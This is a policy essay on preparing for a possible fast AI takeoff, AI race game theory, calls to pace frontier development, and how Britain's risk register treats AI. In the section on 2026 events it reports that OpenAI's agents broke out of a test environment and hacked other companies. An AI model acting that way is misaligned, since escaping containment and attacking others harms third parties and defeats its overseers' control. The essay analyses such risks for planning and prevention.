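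Narayanan and Kapoor would leave out extreme futures because they find them improbable. That is a legitimate reason to drop a scenario, unlike the official's reason that a takeoff would be too fast to affect, and people can argue about it with evidence. In a later essay written jointly with some *AI 2027* authors, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The two sides still disagree about how likely such an event is.

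Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments would be irresponsible to ignore AGI or superintelligence even if it had only a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years. Someone who accepts that figure can agree that a government should have a plan and still object to giving superintelligence three scenarios out of five. Narayanan and Kapoor might reject the figure, since they argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The Government Office for Science also leaves out likelihoods, and says that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty.

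Readers who get no probabilities may supply their own without noticing. If the minister reads a set of five scenarios and treats each as equally likely, the resulting forecast for 2030 will depend on the set. The 2023 British set would imply no chance of an intelligence explosion by then, because it includes one only as a wildcard. The 2026 set would imply a 20 percent chance of Take-Off, and the Canadian set a 60 percent chance of superintelligence.

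## How likely is a fast takeoff, and what can be prepared for it?

The minister needs a better estimate than counting scenarios can give, and it has to start from how a takeoff would work. Researchers improve AI by thinking of changes, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI systems do this work, each improved system can help produce its successor sooner, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

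The main reason to expect a large effect is the number of workers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. AI labour grows far faster. They estimate that computing power for the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year, and that better algorithms multiply that by about three. Improvements made after the main training run multiply it by roughly three again, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at closer to the AI rate.

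### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

More research effort doesn't guarantee faster progress, because later discoveries may be harder to make. Suppose AI does all AI research, and the first doubling of its research ability takes six months. The improved AI then works twice as fast, but the next doubling may also take more work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, each still takes six months. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take under different assumptions.

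| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| **1.2 times as much** | 0.6 | 15 months |
| **1.6 times as much** | 0.8 | 27 months |
| **2 times as much** | 1 | 5 years |
| **2.4 times as much** | 1.2 | 13 years |

Progress accelerates in the top two rows, but the second row still takes more than two years, too slow for a fast takeoff in the sense used here. If the first doubling took two months instead of six, that row would take about nine months. A planner therefore needs to know the starting pace as well as whether progress speeds up.

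Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up research. If they take up a fifth of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, the project can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they avoid the long waits of drug trials, but they need many chips. AI might partly get around this by designing experiments that need less computing power or by choosing better which ones to run.

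Self-improvement is also only one way to reach superintelligence. According to a summary by Mentat, *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 position paper from Google DeepMind, describes three others: building larger systems, finding a new kind of algorithm, and combining many human-level agents. It also lists possible obstacles, including shortages of good training data, energy and hardware. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every domain, sensemaker reports. Someone who requires only that AI outperform the best individual expert would measure a shorter takeoff from the same events.

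Most people expect progress to flatten eventually. In an interview that traeai reposted, Toby Ord says the real question is whether it will accelerate first, and he doesn't think the answer is clear even if AI can replace every human research skill. Specialists also disagree about what current research tools imply. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes some observers who see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

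### What AI companies reported in late 2026

The companies' own research is the best place to look for early acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

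These findings are consistent. If coding takes 30 percent of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project runs only about 1.4 times as fast. A company could automate nearly all its coding and still have to wait for experiments, computing power and decisions.

In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with people still doing much of the work, so his statement may not be a reversal. The apparent difference could also reflect a change in the weeks between the two statements, or the audience, since a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report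 and impressive in an interview. The October report deserves more weight because it assessed acceleration directly.

Other companies describe more automation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The article also reports Anthropic's estimate that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The small share of decisions that humans make may still matter a great deal, because Anthropic said Claude handled the incremental work between major changes of approach, not the changes themselves.

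Researchers could test whether AI can make those larger changes by asking it to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had not seen. Even if AI failed this test, it might still speed up research a great deal, because thousands of smaller contributions can add up.

Some of those smaller contributions are easy to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days on nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that Karpathy had not found by hand. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by about 11 percent. In a similar public competition, entrants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 since May 2024, a 32-fold improvement over 77 records. They credited AI systems with helping on only four recent records.

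If the agent could cut the time by another 11 percent every two days, it would achieve a 32-fold improvement in about two months. It probably couldn't, since it would have taken the easiest gains first. The rows of the table above differ in how quickly those gains run out, which nobody can determine from a two-day run.

A sudden jump in benchmark scores wouldn't settle the question either, because it could come from a large increase in computing power rather than an accelerating loop.

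The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up parts of AI research but that its overall effect was still modest in October. This modest effect is weaker evidence against a later fast takeoff than it seems. If AI can do half of the work instantly, research becomes at most twice as fast. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99 percent it is a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as AI took over the last few tasks that people still do. A company could truthfully report no significant speed-up a year or two before a very large one.

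### From arrival dates to a probability

Forecasters have made many estimates of when AI will automate AI research, but the minister also needs an estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is once that happens. The chance of a fast takeoff by 2035 is roughly the chance of full automation by then, multiplied by the chance that a fast takeoff follows.

Redwood Research's estimate of a bit below 30 percent by the end of 2028 and METR's median of late 2032 would both fit a chance of 55 to 75 percent by 2035. The other factor is far more uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but their claim is about technology in general and could come true even if AI took five years to move from human level to far beyond it.

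If the minister gives a fast takeoff a 10 percent chance of following automation, the overall probability by 2035 is about 6 to 8 percent. At 50 percent, it is about 28 to 38 percent. These conditional figures are illustrations rather than survey results, and a reasonable estimate could fall anywhere between them. The technology ministry's invented overall figure of 50 percent looks high, since it would require roughly a 75 percent chance of automation and a two-thirds chance that a fast takeoff followed. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Canadian scenarios, think no government could responsibly ignore a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years, and even 6 percent is slightly higher than that.

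### Which preparations can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an objection to preparing for these changes. A sceptic might argue that if superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, whereas if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. The sceptic concludes that people should work on alignment and leave everything else until later.

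They agree that this is right for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand will achieve little once AI can do it better, so extra effort now helps only until then. They see limited value in preparing today for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait.

| Reason not to wait | Their example | A parallel for the ministry |
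|---|---|---|
| **The problem arrives before AI that can solve it** | People use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country | Attackers disable hospital software before hospitals have better defences |
| **The opportunity to act closes early** | Treaties, new institutions and human training can take years | Hospitals need time to buy backup systems and practise using them |
| **Early work improves the help that AI later gives** | Officials doing sensitive work can't easily use the best models | The ministry approves a secure system before an emergency |

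Opportunities can also close because people learn who is winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Both could agree to share while neither knows who will lead, but once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share.

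A faster takeoff strengthens the case for early work. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to install backup systems. If AI takes five years to go from human level to far beyond it, the ministry can start after the change begins and still finish in time. If it takes six months, the ministry has to start at least a year beforehand. A faster takeoff therefore means that more tasks must start before it begins, whereas the ministry's official treated speed as a reason to drop them all.

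AI advisers would ease this problem only partly, because people would still need time to understand their advice and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

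Governments can save some of that time by deciding in advance what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The Google findings show that choosing a trigger would be hard. AI already writes most of the company's code, so a trigger based on coding would have gone off without any significant acceleration. A trigger based on measured acceleration might go off very late. A ministry could use both, taking inexpensive steps, such as checking emergency contacts, after the first and more expensive ones after the second.

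They also propose ways to slow the explosion itself, such as mandatory safety tests before release, which they think would probably need international agreement. They suggest that faster algorithmic progress now could make the later explosion gentler by using up some of the available improvements. This could easily backfire, because it would give hospitals less time to prepare and, if new discoveries led to others, would not use up the available improvements at all.

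In a July 2026 open letter, reprinted by Jack Clark of Anthropic, staff at the major Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and senior scientists from OpenAI and Google. Their request makes sense only if they think people can still influence the speed of a takeoff.

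### A research agenda that expects gradual progress

*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) applies the argument for waiting, or "punting", to AI strategy research. It argues that there are more open questions than researchers have time for, and that AI will eventually provide far more capacity to answer them, so research done today on a late-stage question could turn out to be orders of magnitude less valuable than it looks. The post therefore recommends concentrating on the early part of the transition, which ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. Its guess is that this will take about five years, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15.

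Under this rule, researchers would postpone much of the work on aligning or governing superintelligent AI, along with space law and the welfare of digital minds. They would instead work on questions such as which early uses of AI to speed up, how to stop people from concentrating power, and whether AI could seek power before it becomes superintelligent.

The post assumes "some degree of continuity in AI progress", so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding large ones. It also notes that the early period comes before superintelligence "except in very hard takeoff worlds". If AI went from today's abilities to superintelligence within weeks, researchers might never have a period in which 100 times as much help was available and the important decisions were still open. The questions they had postponed would then go unanswered.

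This makes the agenda a plan for a slower takeoff, and its authors are clear about that. They criticise some existing work for imagining that superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's, and they would postpone much of that work. They accept that people with other expectations could reasonably prioritise superintelligence. They also recommend a low-effort first attempt at many of the postponed questions, in case they have misjudged which ones can wait. The ministry's unit could have taken a similar precaution by keeping a single line about a fast takeoff in its file.

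In the comments, Ord argued that the prospect of later help from AI should lower a question's priority rather than rule it out. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 percent chance that it will add almost nothing. Work done today then keeps about half its value. If returns are logarithmic, people should spend about half as much on this question as on an equally important one that AI will not help with. If the chance of help is 90 percent, they should spend about a tenth as much.

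One author agreed with the mathematics but questioned two parts of the argument. Someone who works on a late-stage question is working for the worlds where AI help doesn't come in time, so they should ask how much they can achieve there. The author thought those worlds looked significantly worse, but was unsure whether people had more or less leverage in them. It might also be possible to make timely help more likely. The author also thought confidence above 90 percent could be reasonable for some questions, just as people before the industrial revolution might have safely predicted that somebody would think harder about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

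Ord still found it hard to go above 90 percent for more than a few topics. Outside researchers might not have access to the best AI, people might need an answer early so that others had time to get used to it, and AI might become excellent at engineering well before it became good at philosophy. The last possibility is especially relevant to a fast takeoff, because AI research depends heavily on skills that companies can train and test, while good strategic judgement is harder to check.

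Ord's rule lets the ministry account for a fast takeoff without assuming one will happen. If the unit thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fast takeoff will leave no time for AI help, and another 10 percent chance that help won't arrive for other reasons, it should spend about 30 percent as much on a late-stage question as on an equally important early one.

Another commenter pointed out that the case for waiting is strongest for work that is almost entirely thinking. Monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them also take equipment, people and time, so postponing them looks risky if later events move quickly. The same applies to the ministry's hospitals. More AI researchers might design a better backup generator, but somebody would still have to deliver it.

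### Why planners set fast takeoff aside

Most published reasons for giving a fast takeoff less attention are about how likely it is. GO-Science judged an intelligence explosion unlikely by 2030, Google DeepMind's safety researchers argued that AI doesn't progress in sudden jumps, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades. *Which questions can't we punt?* cites both an expectation of gradual progress and a belief that later researchers will do better work.

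It comes closest to filtering for actionability when it advises spending little time on events beyond a "foresight horizon". The authors doubt that anyone can reason reliably about a future so different from the present and work out what to do about it today. But this doubt is more about what people can know than what they can influence, and it also applies to the period after a slow takeoff.

Many officials may never have considered a fast takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse found it remarkable in 2025 how few important decision-makers had taken the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. That explanation no longer works for the AI industry, which can hardly have overlooked self-improving AI. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called the industry's trillion-dollar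 spending a bet on it. People can make that bet without expecting self-improvement to take only months.

This evidence suggests that planners neglect a fast takeoff more because they doubt it or are unfamiliar with it than because they feel powerless. Published reasons are an imperfect guide, since a planner who feels powerless may find it easier to write "unlikely", and remarks like the official's are seldom published. Over time, planners' responses to new evidence should help reveal their reasons. If a company reports that AI has sped up its research as a whole, planners who thought a fast takeoff improbable ought to reconsider, but those who think nothing can be done would still see no reason to prepare.

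## Is the AI race locked in, and does saying so help to lock it in?

Planners who set aside a fast takeoff mostly doubt it will happen. A locked-in race is harder to dismiss as unlikely, because AI companies are already competing hard. People disagree mainly about whether anyone could make them slow down.

### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards advanced AI or slow down and make it safer. The payoffs are invented, and the first number in each cell is A's.

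| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B slows, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by slowing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each country would still gain a point by breaking the promise.

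Now suppose the countries agree to inspections that have a 50 percent chance of catching a country that races alone, with a penalty of 4 points. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average instead of 5, so neither country would want to abandon mutual slowing, which is worth 4. But mutual racing is stable as well, because a country that slowed alone would get 1 instead of 2. Each country's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing is better only if *q* is more than one half.

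So anyone who calls the race locked in claims either that countries can't remove the incentive to cheat or that, even if they did, they could never trust each other enough to slow down.

A race among companies may be less locked in than a race between countries. Congress could authorize inspections and fines for American AI companies, so a law might be enough to stop a race among them. No authority has similar power over the United States and China. The two races are also connected, since a company that fears a Chinese lead has a reason, or at least an excuse, to oppose such a law.

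### When slowing is in a country's own interest

Researchers disagree about which game countries are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma, like the game with inspections. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also raise the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. A state that puts its own survival first should then prefer joint restraint.

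Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe must be for this to hold. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that pauses develops superintelligence more slowly and with no risk. A country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a catastrophe that harms both countries. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*.

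Take two evenly matched countries in a contest where the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. With the outcome fairly predictable from the countries' capabilities, a country that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent, so it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. The model's formulas give these thresholds for evenly matched countries:

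| | Only mutual racing is stable | The result depends on trust | Each should pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, fairly predictable contest** | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, less predictable contest** | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| **Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, fairly predictable contest** | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

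Someone who thinks losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as winning would be good should therefore pause even if the rival races. But this result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If a leader puts the risk at 1 percent instead of 15, and expects the same gain in speed from racing, losing control would have to be about 38 times as bad as winning is good for mutual pausing to be stable.

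Suppose instead that the race is unequal, with *C* at 2 and one country having a 90 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader should then pause regardless of what the other does, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind should race, because its only real hope of winning is to cut corners while the leader is careful. It would join a pause only if *C* were above about 3.7. Policies that widen a country's lead, such as limits on selling chips to its rival, could therefore make that country more willing to pause and its rival less willing.

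The model assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which favours pausing. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a stable pause, and they note that a country that loses may keep developing its own superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Still, the model is a good answer to the claim that racing must always be in a country's interest. Root (2026) comes to a similar view in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a separate set of games for RAND in which shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

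### What happened in 43 simulated races

Modelers assume that players work out their best move. To see what people do under pressure, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024 (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024). Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, and each tries to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

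Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research defected. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In almost all the games, facilitators explicitly offered the winning team the option to delay deployment. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it, though many players knew about AI safety and had spent the game telling others how important it was.

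Timing seems to have mattered a great deal. Negotiations near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to satisfy both countries. Teams had the best prospects when they recognised the problem early, spent years building trust and then signed treaties with strict verification. Facilitators also made defection easier or harder depending on how much effort the teams had put into verification, much as inspections change the payoffs in the example.

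The designers built a race into the rules, so these games are better evidence about how people behave in a race than about whether a race has to happen. The findings also come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Players face no real consequences when they gamble with humanity's survival, which may make them more reckless than a real president would be.

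### What companies and governments did in 2026

The heads of the real companies became much more willing to discuss slowing down. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The incident also led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So one company did stop alone for a while, but it did so because of its own security failure, not to slow the race.

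A week later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on pacing AI development. It had 1,171 signatories in one count and 1,324 in a later one that Willison (2026) reported. The letter describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is a prisoner's dilemma, and asks for technical and governance tools that might get them out of it. thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that OpenAI endorsed the effort but spoke of a need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

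On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed within hours. In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under it, a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

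The US government was less receptive. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That is a reasonable suspicion about any industry that asks for regulation, but it doesn't bear on whether a slowdown is possible.

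China objected too, partly because Amodei's September essay also urged Washington not to sell it powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, a request Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A foreign ministry spokesperson responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

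Yet less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching announcements from both governments, although the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The talks had begun by 11 November, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). However, Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit produced no binding agreement and that Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". An incident channel might build some trust, but it does not reduce what either country could gain by racing alone.

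Chinese experts and officials have since given different signals. On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", as Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Six days later a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, didn't say yes or no, but called for timely measures to prevent loss of control and for a global framework negotiated through the United Nations and similar bodies, according to 张 (2026) in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？* ("Does China agree to a coordinated slowdown of AI?"). The government might have been keeping its options open for a deal or avoiding the subject.

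The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that the race is locked in. The two governments are talking, and neither has formally refused to slow down. But they haven't announced any of the inspections or penalties that would make an agreement hold.

### How far views have moved since 2022

In December 2022 the AI researcher Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*. It seemed to Grace that people worried about extinction from AI had "historically dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing it down (quoted from TYPE III AUDIO's recording of the essay). Grace found this odd, because the same people were enthusiastic about enormous efforts to solve alignment, and slowing AI down was not obviously harder. Even in 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that hopes for an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI race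 is not a prisoner's dilemma*.

Less than four years after Grace's essay, the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. Anyone who dismissed a slowdown in 2022 as politically impossible would have underestimated how many powerful people would come to support it. Estimates of political feasibility age badly partly because they include guesses about other people's opinions, which can change quickly after a shock such as the July break-in. The estimates also affect each other. If everyone declines to work on an idea because nobody else takes it seriously, it will continue to look hopeless.

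But support for a slowdown doesn't mean that one is happening. The July letter is a request for tools, and Google published a safety report for a new model the month after Amodei's September call. Suppose a planner in 2022 had thought a slowdown needed four things: a 5 percent chance that company leaders would back it, then a 20 percent chance that governments would agree, a 50 percent chance that inspectors could verify compliance, and a 50 percent chance that the agreement would last. The overall chance would have been 0.25 percent. Raising the first figure to 90 percent and leaving the rest alone makes it 4.5 percent. The planner's original estimate would have been too low by a factor of 18, but the race would still be very likely to continue.

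So planners have good reason to distrust tractability estimates based on the current political mood and to revisit them often, but much less reason to conclude that a slowdown is now likely. Grace's essay is a single example, and people more readily remember causes that seemed hopeless but later gained support than those that never did.

### Whether calling the race inevitable helps to cause it

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. They argue that such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

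The game with inspections shows one way this could happen. Suppose each country thinks the other has a 60 percent chance of slowing. Slowing is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both slow. If speeches and reports then convince each country that the race is unstoppable, and the 60 percent falls to 40, slowing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. Both countries race, and the reports seem to have been right. In the prisoner's dilemma without inspections, such talk would change nothing, because racing is always a point better whatever each country believes about the other.

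Talk of a locked-in race could still do harm there by preventing the inspections. They take years and money to develop, and a government that believes no agreement is reachable has no reason to pay for them. Without inspections, cheating remains advantageous, so no agreement is reachable. Filtering for actionability can therefore help make an option hopeless by dropping it because it seems hopeless, a harm that the ministry's fast-takeoff example doesn't show.

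In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race between the United States and China for global dominance through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies, and that many people who promote the idea of a race with China benefit from it through investment and looser regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also doubt that a race to AGI is under way. They point out that OpenAI has used competition with China as an argument against copyright rules, and that a US congressional commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China may feel it has to race if the idea of a race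 takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

Some evidence suggests that the AI race is at least partly real. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's ambition rather than a national programme, but that might not reassure a rival government. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves acknowledged in 2018 that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, including China's stated goal of leading the world in AI. If competition produces such talk and the talk intensifies competition, both will increase together, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Leaders also have intelligence agencies, so they don't rely on think-tank reports to learn what a rival is doing.

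Talking about danger may also have a different effect from talking about inevitability. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader who comes to see uncontrolled AI as more costly has more reason to pause. A leader who comes to believe the rival will never pause has less reason to do so, over the wide range of costs where the result depends on trust. A report that describes a race as both catastrophic and unstoppable has both effects.

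Keeping quiet about the race, however, leaves people unprepared for it. If the ministry's unit removed the great-power race from its file for fear of encouraging it, the minister would be planning for a calmer world than the one that will probably arrive. The omission would also do very little to slow the race, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to change course over a mid-sized country's internal planning document. Careful wording matters much more for the head of a leading AI company or an American official, because the other side reads their public statements closely.

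Neither concern requires anyone to hide what they believe. The unit could write "we think there is a 75 percent chance that the race continues to 2035, mainly because nobody has agreed on inspections". Hospitals and the army would then know what to prepare for, and diplomats would know what would have to change. Writing "the race is inevitable" would give hospitals and the army no more information, and it would suggest to diplomats that their work is pointless.

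### What people can do while the race continues

Even if the AI race continues, it can still be more or less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. For example, it could make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. This approach lets a government prepare without first settling whether anyone can stop the race, although a rival might see some of the military preparations as racing.

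Countries can also make losing the race less damaging. In Roussel and colleagues' model, letting the loser keep 30 percent of the prize halves the cost at which mutual pausing becomes stable, from 1.6 to 0.8. After their 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. They reported that teams stole AI models or research secrets in every game. Better security would make it harder for a trailing country to catch up by theft, and might make the leader less afraid to slow down.

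Verification is worth developing even though nobody has agreed to use it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that he would like AI companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. If a serious accident later made both governments want to slow down, they could act much sooner with tested inspection methods than if they had to invent them during the crisis.

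## How can planners prepare for futures they cannot prevent?

Governments already prepare for many events they can't prevent. For example, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists severe space weather and a nuclear miscalculation "not involving the UK or its allies" among the country's most significant risks. A fast takeoff is not on that list, but the official rules suggest that its omission has little to do with whether Britain could influence one.

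### What Britain's risk assessment leaves out

The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), in which government departments estimate the likelihood and impact of possible emergencies. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reports that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. An older government description of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, confirms both limits. It adds that an attack below the minimum probability could still qualify if there was credible evidence that someone intended and was able to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable.

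The two-year limit is now out of date for accidents and natural hazards. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register sets a limit of five years for these and two for attacks, and the 2026 guide uses the same limits. The guide doesn't mention a minimum probability, and its lowest band covers everything below 0.2 percent.

These limits are based on time and likelihood, not on whether officials can influence the event. Under the older method, officials could also leave out a risk because its impact was too small, because a likelier risk would have similar effects, or because they had too little evidence to assess it. The method did not list being unable to prevent the event as a reason.

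A fast takeoff would easily pass the likelihood test. Even a 6 percent chance by 2035, near the low end of the illustrative estimates, averages about 0.7 percent a year, nearly 700 times the old minimum. But a five-year period would exclude any takeoff after 2031, and officials could reasonably say they had too little evidence to assess one.

The way the government classifies AI probably matters more. The guide treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change: a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The Cabinet Office says governments tend to respond to chronic risks by changing policy rather than making emergency plans. A takeoff lasting a few months would be an emergency, but this classification puts it in the category emergency planners are least likely to examine. The guide partly makes up for this by requiring departments to show how AI could worsen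 sudden emergencies.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the science department's separate AI risk register already included them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A hospital manager who consults only the national register may therefore never see these scenarios. The AI pages of the UK government's public *Chronic Risks Analysis* mention a possible AI arms race but not loss of control or a fast takeoff.

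Britain also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as failures of essential services. A hospital with backup power is better off whether a storm, a criminal or an AI system cuts the electricity, so this approach gives some protection even against futures that nobody listed. It works less well when many services fail at once, because each service's emergency plan may rely on the other services. Under the older method, officials noted which risks were linked but scored only single events.

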